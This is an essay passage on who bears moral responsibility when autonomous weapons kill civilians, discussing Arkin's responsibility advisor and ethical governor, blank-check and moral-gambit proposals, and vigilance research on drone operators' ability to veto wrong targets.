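Policy F saves more lives than E, but only by exposing a million people to five times their original risk, and they could reasonably object. Under G some people gain more than others, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G. The attacking side's soldiers would no longer be at risk, and civilians on the other side would face less danger than from an all-human force. Simpson and Müller require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible.

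Both requirements matter when a person approves each target. If operators in version B cannot recognise a mistake, they remove very little of the risk, so the army cannot rely on their checks to claim that its weapon is safe enough. It has to show that the software is safe enough without them. If the army could feasibly have provided the video and extra minutes of version A, version B also breaks the second requirement. The people who chose it would then be to blame for exposing civilians to a needless risk, even if the operator did everything the job allowed.

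A person or organization may also be responsible without being to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small share of patients. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. Baum and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability, under which someone who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions is responsible regardless of fault. An army that fielded the drone had many such opportunities, but the conscript in version B had almost none, so even this kind of responsibility would rest mainly on others.

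### What these arguments depend on

The claim that nobody is to blame holds only for a limited class of weapons. It requires that the people who deploy a weapon can neither estimate how often it will go wrong nor restrict its use to places where its mistakes would do little harm. That may be true of a weapon that keeps learning during a war. It is much less plausible for software that the army tested before use and has not changed since, provided that the test conditions resembled the actual ones and the people deploying it were told the results.

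The claim that a particular approver is blameless is easier to defend. In version B, it holds if the operator had no evidence besides the label, had no good reason to reject the target for lack of evidence, and had made no earlier choice that put them or others in this position. If any of these conditions is false, the operator may be to blame for something, though perhaps only for taking an unjustified risk. In version A, the argument from lack of control fails at its first step, unless people with time and evidence turn out to be much worse at questioning a machine's recommendation than they and their superiors could reasonably expect.

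Calling the operator in Version C negligent assumes that an ordinary person, after hours in which nothing needed stopping, can still notice a warning, understand it and use the veto within a few seconds. If hardly anyone can do this, the failure to veto is weak evidence that the operator was at fault, and the decision to rely on such a veto becomes harder to defend.

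## Proposals under which a person accepts responsibility in advance

Some engineers and philosophers propose that, before the weapon is launched, a person agree to answer for whatever it does. An inquiry would then not have to work out what an operator could have noticed in twenty seconds, because somebody would already have accepted the blame. If this works, an army can close a responsibility gap by having someone sign an agreement. Even the operator in version B might be responsible for the deaths at the farm, simply because they had agreed to be.

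### The responsibility advisor

The most detailed design comes from Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a "responsibility advisor", software that explains an operator's duties before a mission and records that the operator accepts responsibility. The proposal is partly a reply to Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Arkin and his co-authors think the problem is solvable if responsibility is clear at every step of deployment, though they say it would be naive to expect the advisor to settle every case.

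The weapon follows two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may shoot, and they rule certain attacks out. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission and specify what the robot must attack. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and an obligation requires it to fire. During the mission a separate program, the "ethical governor", enforces these rules. The advisor presents them to a person beforehand, in five steps:

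1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server checks whether this person may run a mission.
2. The user chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already screened. They can read its summary and history, compare it with other missions, or rehearse it in simulation.
3. The screen shows the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the user clicks a box to confirm that they are familiar with each. The program then displays related cases from the news, with the laws of war that apply and a rating of each case's relevance.
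4. The screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training, and the user accepts these in the same way.
5. The user types their name to accept final responsibility for the mission. The program passes the rules to the governor, and the mission can begin.

The full design, which the prototype only partly implements, also requires the explanations to make clear how the system establishes that an attack is necessary, determines that a target is legitimate, and keeps the force proportionate. The user would have to read what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions.

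Arkin and colleagues are not quite clear about what the typed name covers. In one passage, the user accepts responsibility for the conduct of the mission. In another, the operator accepts responsibility for "his role in committing the system to the battlefield". The second responsibility is much narrower, and much easier to defend because the operator really does commit the system. This reading also fits the rest of the design, which assigns separate responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement, those who translate them into code, and the developers who formulate each rule.

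Even with an advisor and an ethical governor, the drone that attacked the lorry might have killed the farm workers. They died because the software mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher, and the rules would have covered only what to do about a launcher once it was identified. Given that label, the governor's rules would have required an attack, and they would not have prohibited it if the sensors had registered no civilians. The person who typed their name could have sincerely agreed with every rule without learning that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes, unless the explanation of how the system recognises targets included its known mistakes.

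### Overriding the weapon's rules

The advisor also handles cases in which the operator disagrees with the governor during a mission. The governor sets a "permission-to-fire" variable to true or false, and the operator can reverse it with an override.

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Final setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | No | False | The weapon cannot fire |
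| False (do not fire) | Yes | True | The weapon can fire, against the governor's recommendation |
| True (permission to fire) | No | True | The weapon has an obligation to fire |
| True (permission to fire) | Yes | False | The operator has withdrawn permission, and the weapon cannot fire |

In logic this is an "exclusive or", meaning that the weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

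To make the weapon fire against a prohibition, as in the second row, the operator must read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then authorise the override separately. This two-key rule requires two valid messages in the correct order, neither sent from the vehicle that carries the weapon. The system immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues adopt the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that only an "imminent catastrophe" could justify setting the laws of war aside, and they add that it may be wiser to leave this override out altogether.

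They hold that if it is used, the robot becomes an extension of the soldier, and the operators must accept all responsibility. This seems right, but accepting responsibility adds little to the responsibility they already have. Suppose two officers read a warning that the target is a hospital, acknowledge it and order the attack. They know what they are doing and could refrain. They would be just as much to blame if nobody had asked them to accept responsibility.

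Stopping an attack, as in the fourth row, takes only one person at the console, and it works immediately, without the operator having to go through an explanation first. This is the veto that the operator in version C has. It makes sense for the two procedures to differ, since a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken attack and is easier to put right. But in the third row, which is the normal case, the weapon fires without anyone having to do anything. The only acceptance on record is the name somebody typed before launch, when the lorry might have been thirty kilometres from the farm.

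Arkin and colleagues tested whether the advisor displayed a mission's obligations and prohibitions correctly. An experimenter played a naive user who tried to log on and run a mission in two scenarios. The first recreated a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor displayed both an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The second scenario came from video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents, killing two, and were then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the duties owed to prisoners under the laws of war.

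The test showed that the prototype could display the right text for two missions. It did not involve real operators or measure whether anyone understood the rules, remembered them or decided differently because of them. Arkin and colleagues left that to later experiments, which were to compare people who had used the advisor with people who had not.

### Matthias's objections to the ethical governor

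Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap", criticised the larger system that includes the advisor. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) calls the word "governor" misleading. The word comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, and the engine's owner has every reason to want it to work. Whoever designs or operates a war robot has conflicting interests, because a rule that protects the other side may get in the way of winning. He was blunter in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, where he argued that an impartial morality would sometimes favour the enemy, so the military can be expected to install an interpretation that favours itself.

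This objection applies fully to the advisor. The same army writes the obligations, screens the missions, trains the user and decides what the explanations include. It also benefits from the typed name, since after a disaster it can point to a person who accepted responsibility. So it has little incentive to add a page on its classifier's mistakes, because that page might lead the user to refuse to sign.

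Matthias also argues that the governor treats moral behaviour as correcting deviations from a reference action, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. This objection applies less to the advisor, because it does not replace anyone's conscience. A person can decline to type their name, and can stop the weapon later if they have a console. But a user who thinks one obligation is wrong can only accept it or abandon the mission. None of the five steps lets them amend it, or accept the others and record an objection. In the interview, Matthias recalled people in Nazi Germany who saved lives by refusing orders. A useful record would preserve that kind of objection as carefully as consent.

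Matthias's third complaint is that the governor confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. He gave Reisener and Lehr an example from the rules for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin had quoted in a book. One rule protects civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, and Matthias took this to include airliners. The contradiction is not a serious problem for the governor, because it gives prohibitions priority and so would not permit an attack on an airliner recognised as civilian. It is a bigger problem for a person who has ticked off both rules, because they have accepted whatever the rules imply together and may not have noticed that the rules need interpreting.

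The confusion also affects what an acceptance means. The advisor mostly presents legal and military duties, so confirming them shows that a person knows what the army expects, but an attack can follow the rules of engagement and still be wrong. The full design included ethicists' opinions to help with this, and these would help more if the ethicists did not work for the army.

Matthias's last objection is that such systems would regulate killing without public scrutiny or democratic control. He says a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and only a few developers know what the code does. The advisor reports overrides to international authorities, but an attack that follows the rules, like the one on the lorry, would not trigger a report.

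### A blank check signed in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, think Arkin's advisor fails for a different reason. They take Sparrow's weapon to be a robot that can choose its own ends and disobey its rules. They argue that Arkin avoids Sparrow's problem instead of solving it, because he restores human responsibility by confining the robot within rules. They accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmer, the robot or a commander who never agreed to take the blame.

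Under one proposal, a commander such as a president or a general would agree, before any robot went to war, to take the blame or praise for everything the robots did. The proposal's term for this is "blank check" responsibility, because the signer does not know what they will have to answer for. The agreement could be a condition of holding high office, so that the officeholder gives up some freedom in exchange for prestige. It would bind the signer even if it were their only connection to a particular killing.

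Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, which also blames somebody without showing that they caused the harm, but they believe that consent removes the unfairness. The signer must be informed and sign freely. If somebody forces them to sign, the signer is not liable, and whoever forced them is arguably responsible for what the robots do. Lower-ranking soldiers could also record whether they were willing to use the weapons and so accept a share of the responsibility.

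They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the ship's officers do even when no clear causal chain leads back to the captain. They also expect the arrangement to make people careful, because a commander who will face punishment for a robot's killings has a strong reason to check how it behaves. In their view, the army should not deploy a robot if nobody is willing to sign for it. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop the development of such weapons.

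Requiring someone to accept responsibility in advance has some merit as a way to keep dangerous weapons out of use. A general who refuses to sign for a weapon may know something about it that the manufacturer doesn't mention. Champagne and Tonkens consider the objection that the army could punish one signer, find another and carry on. They reply that people learn from past disasters and would become less willing to sign.

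These proposals depend on the person who accepts responsibility actually facing consequences. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody. An officer who expects the same outcome risks fairly little by accepting responsibility in advance.

If the consequences of signing are severe, officers may refuse to sign for a weapon that would have saved lives. Henry Miller, who led the American regulators' review of the first genetically engineered insulin, recalled that after four months his supervisor agreed it was safe and effective but would not approve it, worried about how a quick approval would look if something went wrong. Military officers could reason similarly, since an inquiry is more likely to summon the person who used a weapon than the person who left it in storage.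 *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu, argues that a commander who refuses a more precise AI system and relies on a less discriminating human process does not stay innocent by abstaining. If that is right, officers may also have to justify refusing to sign.

### The moral gambit

A stricter proposal is the "moral gambit". People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon take the gambit if they go ahead knowing that the weapon may behave unpredictably, hope that it will not, and accept responsibility for the outcome either way. Defenders of this proposal object that under a blank check a person may be responsible merely because of their rank, which makes the responsibility nominal. They want "meaningful moral responsibility", which must be justified by what the person did, fair given what they knew, and accepted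 by them as a judgement on their own character.

Nobody may order a person to take the gambit of accepting responsibility in advance, and no job may carry that responsibility automatically. The army must also make an informed decision possible. Among other things, it should buy systems that people can interpret, assess how predictable they are, give the decision-maker technical training and full information about how the system was developed, and arrange audits and remedies for mistakes. Having an officer read a list of rules and type their name would not meet this standard.

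Even a fully informed volunteer is not permitted to take the gambit with a lethal weapon, because it would risk other people's lives. Civilians are immune from deliberate attack, and using a weapon that cannot be relied on to recognise them fails to respect that immunity. Combatants may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that an enemy will kill them intentionally and under shared rules, not because someone took a risk on how a machine would behave. The gambit's defenders therefore permit it only for non-lethal weapons, and only when the risk of accidental deaths is as low as possible.

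The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less clear than this suggests, because it depends on a weapon's purpose and not its effect. A system meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it kills people. The drone in the lorry case was searching for rocket launchers, which are equipment, but they have crews, and an army that fires a missile at a launcher expects to kill them. It would be perverse to allow the gambit just because the officer's paperwork mentioned the launcher and not its crew.

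The restriction to non-lethal weapons also shows that accepting responsibility is not enough to make a risk to strangers permissible. If it were, it would make lethal risks permissible too. An officer who accepts responsibility for the farm workers does not make them any safer by doing so.

### From "she accepted" to "she is responsible"

Champagne and Tonkens need acceptance to do more than identify a person. They say that the signer deserves the punishment, and that we need not assume a person must have caused an act to be morally responsible for it. The best support for this is that promises create obligations where none existed. Someone who stands surety for a loan promises the bank to repay it if the borrower does not. If the borrower defaults, the surety owes the money without having borrowed or spent any of it.

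But the surety owes only what the promise covered. The bank may demand the money and resent the surety for refusing to pay, but the surety does not become a liar if the borrower lied to get the loan. A debt can pass from one person to another because the bank gets what it is owed whoever pays. Blame for a wrongful killing concerns how a particular person acted towards the victims, and another person's promise does not change that.

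A commander who signs for a weapon usually also sends it out, so the effect of signing alone is hard to see. Suppose instead that a general at headquarters, who has no authority over the drone, signs a statement accepting responsibility for everything it does. She is fully informed and under no pressure, and the army would have launched the drone without her signature. After the attack on the lorry, the driver's widow can hold the general to her word and insist that she appear before the inquiry, apologise and help to pay compensation. But the general seems the wrong person for the widow to be angry with about her husband's death, because the general did nothing to make the attack more likely and could not have stopped it.

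Acceptance is not necessary for blame either. The officer in the previous section who demanded the twenty-second system, knowing that it confused pipes with launch tubes, would still be to blame if she refused to sign a form accepting responsibility. If refusing could remove blame, the most careless commanders would have the most reason to refuse. Defenders of the moral gambit require that a person's responsibility be justified by their intentions, choices and understanding, yet they also want it to extend to outcomes that nobody could predict. A person who recklessly decides to deploy such a weapon is to blame for that decision with or without the acceptance. But if the decision was reasonable and the outcome unforeseeable, the acceptance would have to make the person blameworthy by itself, and the examples of the surety and the general suggest that it cannot.

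A navy may remove a captain from command because the watch officer ran the ship aground, and the captain may have agreed to this rule when taking the post. The removal then follows from the terms of the post and does not show that the captain did anything wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility a person can take on simply by deciding to. David Enoch compares taking responsibility to promising. He thinks people can, and sometimes ought to, make themselves responsible for things at the edge of their agency, such as harm they caused by accident or something their child did. Maximilian Kiener applies the idea to AI but rejects the "blank check," in which a person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a system does. He thinks a person can choose to take on answerability, a duty to answer to those the system harmed, but not liability to blame or punishment.

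Kiener's restriction seems right for weapons. Accepting responsibility can create a duty to explain the attack to an inquiry and to the families, and a duty to compensate the families, although the state would normally have to pay because an officer's salary would not cover much. It can also create a duty of care before the attack, for example to read the test reports, ask about errors and refuse to launch if the answers are poor. All three duties matter to the people harmed, who might otherwise be referred from one office to another.

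The duty of care can lead indirectly to blame. An officer who agrees to check the drone's error rate and neglects to do so is like the watch officer who falls asleep. Her acceptance gave her the duty, but she is to blame for the deaths only if she could have checked and checking would have prevented them.

### Acceptance under orders, without understanding or out of habit

Champagne and Tonkens support their proposal with the example of informed consent, as in medical research, and claim that consent transfers at least some responsibility to the person who gives it. In medicine, though, the person who consents is normally the one who bears the risk. A patient who agrees to an operation waives certain complaints if it goes wrong despite proper care. The patient is not to blame for a complication, and the surgeon is still to blame for carelessness. With an autonomous weapon, the officer consents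 but the farm workers bear the risk, so she cannot waive any complaint on their behalf.

Even the duties that acceptance can create depend on how a person came to accept them. If the conscript from the previous section types his name on the advisor's last screen with a sergeant standing behind him, because refusing would mean prison, he has hardly agreed to anything, and on Champagne and Tonkens's own terms he is not liable. Pressure is often weaker, as when an officer knows that colleagues who decline missions do not get promoted. She can still decline, so her acceptance probably counts, but it gives her superiors no right to treat it as freely given. The same difficulty arises when a president must accept responsibility as a condition of office. A president may have sought office to reform schools and signed the blank check only because the office required it.

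Acceptance is weaker still when the person does not understand what they are accepting. A click on "next" shows only that the screen displayed a text and somebody pressed a button. The user may have misread an obligation, or understood every word without realising what it would mean in a farming district. If the text was clear and the user had time to read it, not reading it was negligent, and they cannot claim that nobody told them. The advisor's most useful effect on responsibility is probably that it can give a person knowledge they would otherwise lack and leave evidence that the knowledge was available. It can do neither if the army left out the relevant fact.

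The procedure is also likely to lose its effect with repetition. A user who runs the same mission every morning sees the same obligations each time, and by the hundredth may type their name as automatically as a password. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that the human in the loop is a diversion, because a person in that situation has no interest in contradicting the machine. His example was a robot that detects muzzle flash and returns fire within a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for a human to intervene. An officer with an hour to read a mission plan is in a different position, though how readily people agree with a machine when they have time to disagree is an empirical question. If the army knows that its users click through the screens, it cannot treat those clicks as proof that they accepted a duty, and whoever keeps the procedure in place shares the fault for its failures.

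### What the signature does in version D

Advance acceptance seems best suited to Version D, because the officer contributes only before take-off. She cannot use the immediate stop in Arkin's design, since she cannot call the drone back.

Suppose first that the advisor's explanation of how the drone recognises launchers included a test showing that it often mistakes loads of pipes for launch tubes. The officer read this and typed her name anyway, with no urgent military reason. She is to blame for the deaths, as Wood's reasoning about the choice of district implied. The typed name makes it easy to prove what she knew, but she would be just as blameworthy if she had given the order by telephone.

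Now suppose that the explanation described the classifier as reliable, the test reports supported this, and she asked the questions a careful officer would before sincerely accepting responsibility. After the attack she owes the inquiry a full account, and she may lose her post if its terms provide for that. The families can expect an apology from her and compensation from the state. But like the officer in the previous section who had relied on careful test reports, she does not deserve blame for the three deaths, and her acceptance of responsibility does not change that.

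In a third variant, she asked for the test results, but her superior refused to provide them and ordered her to complete the five steps before the hour was up. Her name is still on the final screen. Whether she should have refused depends on how much she suspected and what would have happened to her if she had, so she may not be wholly innocent. But her superior is more to blame, even though he signed nothing, because he withheld the facts and forced the decision.

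## Laboratory studies of long monitoring and sudden intervention

Whether the operator in version C can be blamed depends partly on whether people can watch a screen for hours and then veto an attack within a few seconds. Psychologists have mostly studied long monitoring and sudden intervention separately.

The difficulty of the task depends partly on how often the drone has attacked that day. If the lorry triggers the first warning of the shift, a loud alarm will probably get the operator's attention, and the hard part is understanding the screen in time. But if the drone has already destroyed a dozen real launchers, each after the same warning, the operator has correctly done nothing a dozen times and now has to pick out the one wrong target.

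### Detecting rare signals on a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind.

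In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white dial, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and they had to report each skip. Among those who watched for two hours, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. This decline in the detection of rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement.

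According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. If the same is true of drone operators, most of their decline would happen in the first half hour, so the length of the shift in version C matters less than it seems to.

The decline is also far from total. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories that presented about thirty signals an hour. In one, the share of signals participants detected fell from about 85 per cent to about 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50. Teichner (1972) reviewed 37 studies with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. If an operator can barely tell a pipe from a launch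 tube when fresh, that difficulty is a bigger problem than the length of the shift.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun asked people to report when one disc in a row of six was slightly larger than the others. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2 to 36 per cent, and people detected a greater proportion of the larger discs when these were more common. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects, in a task resembling a baggage check. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when one display in a hundred did.

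This means that in version C, the operator becomes worse at catching wrong targets as better software makes them rarer. The attacks may still become safer overall. In Wolfe's figures, searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when fifty displays in every hundred contained one, which left 3.5 undetected, and 30 per cent when only one display did, which left 0.3. But most of that improvement comes from the software, and the army should not credit it to the person with the veto.

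### Watching a machine that usually works

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. Engineers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then give the operators the tasks that could not be automated, which in practice are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over also requires skills that operators lose when the machine does the work every day, and they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

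The last point is the most serious problem for version C. An army that lets a drone attack by itself because humans are too slow cannot also expect a human to review each attack in the time available. *Humans and Automation* similarly criticizes designers who automate tasks without considering how people will perform, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Raja Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested how well 24 adults caught a machine's failures in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had sixteen faults. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

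For some participants, the software consistently corrected either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating software detected more than 80 per cent of its failures, while those with the steady software still detected far fewer. When the experimenters switched off the automation for the last twenty minutes, the group with the steady software improved but did not catch up.

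It made no significant difference whether the steady software caught 14 faults or 9. Participants seem to have relied too much on software whose performance never changed, even when it missed nearly half the faults. The researchers called this complacency, but the word may be unfair. They had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

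*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. The difference between steady and varying software appeared again after about twenty minutes. But when the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently. On this evidence, an operator who only has to watch one drone has a weaker excuse than one who must also answer the radio and plan routes. However, the sessions lasted half an hour and failures came every few minutes, so the experiments did not test how well people watch for a single failure over a whole afternoon.

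*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013), came closer to the conditions of a real shift. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and had to give input only every ten, twenty or thirty minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the time, but did well by returning to the screen at regular intervals. That strategy is sensible when a problem can wait a few minutes, but in version C the drone would have attacked before the operator looked back, unless an alarm alerted them.

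### Understanding the situation in a few seconds

An alarm can make a person look at the screen without helping them understand it. Psychologists use "situation awareness" to mean perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects this awareness. People made navigation decisions for a car with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide by themselves than those who had been deciding manually. They still perceived the information in front of them but understood less of what it meant. People who had shared the decisions with the computer had less trouble.

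The closest measurements of sudden intervention come from studies of cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. When there was no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers react faster when the situation is urgent and when the signal is a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they are holding a device such as a phone.

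An operator in version C only has to press a button, which takes less time than grasping a steering wheel. But a driver usually knows that the car should not hit whatever is ahead, while the operator has to judge whether the target is legitimate. These takeover times include little or no time for that kind of judgement.

The operator could have saved time by vetoing every attack as soon as the alarm sounded. This would have spared the farm workers, but it would also have stopped every attack on a real launcher, and the army would soon have replaced the operator.

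### Why people miss what they are watching for

An operator who misses a wrong target may have become worse at telling it from a right one, or more reluctant to say that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the proportion of wrong targets that an operator vetoes, and F the proportion of right targets that the operator vetoes by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of target apart, is then

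d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion, which measures reluctance to respond, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose that early in the shift the operator vetoes 84 per cent of wrong targets and 16 per cent of right ones. Then z(H) is about 1 and z(F) about −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. Three hours later, the operator vetoes 50 per cent of wrong targets and 2.3 per cent of right ones. Now z(H) is 0 and z(F) is about −2, so d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1. The operator can distinguish lorries from launchers as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before vetoing.

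Researchers disagree about how much of the vigilance decrement is of this kind. *The vigilance decrement* describes several reversals in the dispute. In 1977, John Swets concluded that people reliably become more reluctant to respond, and that a loss of sensitivity is fairly unusual. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. David Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many such losses could be illusions. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms, so growing reluctance can reduce only their correct detections, which lowers their calculated sensitivity.

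Thomson's group tested the idea by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. The researchers also gave some participants words for animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, the increased reluctance to respond remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics objected that the group had ignored much of the earlier literature.

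Lapses are another possibility. Someone who looks away or daydreams for ten seconds responds to nothing during that time, regardless of their eyesight or criterion. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence of all three changes: reduced sensitivity, greater reluctance to respond and more lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies using the same method confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses.

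The difference matters for blame because an operator can counter growing reluctance by deciding in advance when to veto, but can't rule out lapses that way. Angus Craig reanalysed thirty published studies and argued that growing reluctance is largely an adjustment to experience, since people begin by expecting too many signals and learn how rare they are. An operator who has seen the software be right all week does have grounds to trust it more, but how readily they should veto also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The operator can take this into account before the shift and resolve to veto anything on which launch tubes are not clearly visible.

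Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sort the explanations into two groups. According to depletion theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest can restore. According to resource-sharing theories, the capacity remains, but people gradually give more of it to other tasks and thoughts. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* outlines a related group, underload theories, according to which watching is so undemanding that people start responding automatically and their minds drift. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still regard the cause as unexplained after more than 75 years.

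If depletion theories are right, an operator late in a watch may be unable to do better by trying harder. Resource-sharing theories make the operator look more blameworthy, because the attention was available but went elsewhere. But people rarely decide to let their minds wander, and often notice only afterwards, so the available attention does not show that the operator could have directed it to the task in the few seconds when it was needed.

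### What reduces the number of misses

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Herbert Jenkins found that interrupting a monitoring task for just thirty seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. An army could therefore rotate its operators every half hour, or at least interrupt them, though this would require more staff and some time for handovers.

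Telling people to concentrate is less reliable. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this made no difference. Another group received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Their performance improved sharply after the call, although waiting for it had made their performance worse overall. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement.

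Robison and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on 595 students. For nine minutes, the students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, but only half saw their accuracy for the block just finished. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Under the statistical model, the proportion of zeros detected fell by about 13 percentage points between the first and last blocks without feedback and by about 2 with it. This difference is hard to explain if the decline comes from a resource that only rest can restore.

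Feedback is harder to give to a drone operator, because after a veto nobody may ever find out whether the vehicle was a launcher. An army could insert test signals, such as recorded images of farm lorries labelled as launchers, and tell the operator afterwards how many they caught. This would also make wrong targets more common, which should itself reduce misses. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become infrequent. Wolfe's group found a similar benefit from short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Robison and colleagues report that soldiers who had received feedback while learning to detect improvised bombs outperformed others in a later test without feedback, though their detection still declined during the test.

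People detect signals better when they see and hear them at the same time, when the signals last longer (up to about four seconds), and when they have practised recognising the same signals. In an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider, people who had practised over several hundred trials until detection became automatic showed no decline during the watch. Such practice would probably not help launcher operators, because they have to recognise many kinds of vehicles from many angles.

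Endsley and Kiris's results support giving the operator some of the decisions. Version C could be changed so that the drone holds its fire unless the operator consents. A lapse in attention would then let a launcher escape instead of getting farmers killed. The operator would be in the loop and have more to do, but might come to consent out of habit, just as the operator in the original version does nothing out of habit.

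### How well the results apply to soldiers

Many participants in these experiments are students who have never done the job being simulated. The 595 in Robison's experiment received course credit, and missing a zero would have harmed nobody. Soldiers have more training and stronger motives, but so did the wartime radar observers, who failed in the same way as Mackworth's participants later did. Motivation probably helps, since people in several experiments did better when they were rewarded for good performance, but those observers still missed submarines.

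The operator's task is also easier than the laboratory tasks in one way and harder in another. Mackworth's participants had to spot a slight irregularity 36 times an hour. The operator in version C receives an explicit warning, which is easier to notice, but may have to catch a wrong target only once in a month. The effect of complex displays is also uncertain. When Jack Adams and colleagues asked people to monitor between six and thirty-six sources at once, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison found a much steeper decline than usual with only three displays.

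Nearly all of these results are averages. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* reports that stress, motivation and the tendency to mind-wander affect how much a person's performance declines. Cummings's second-best performer was often distracted, which shows how little distraction alone reveals about a person's results. An average fall of ten percentage points might mean that everyone became slightly worse, or that a few people stopped watching while the rest carried on as before. Investigators of the deaths at the farm would want to know which of these people the operator resembled.

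### When a likely failure excuses the person who failed

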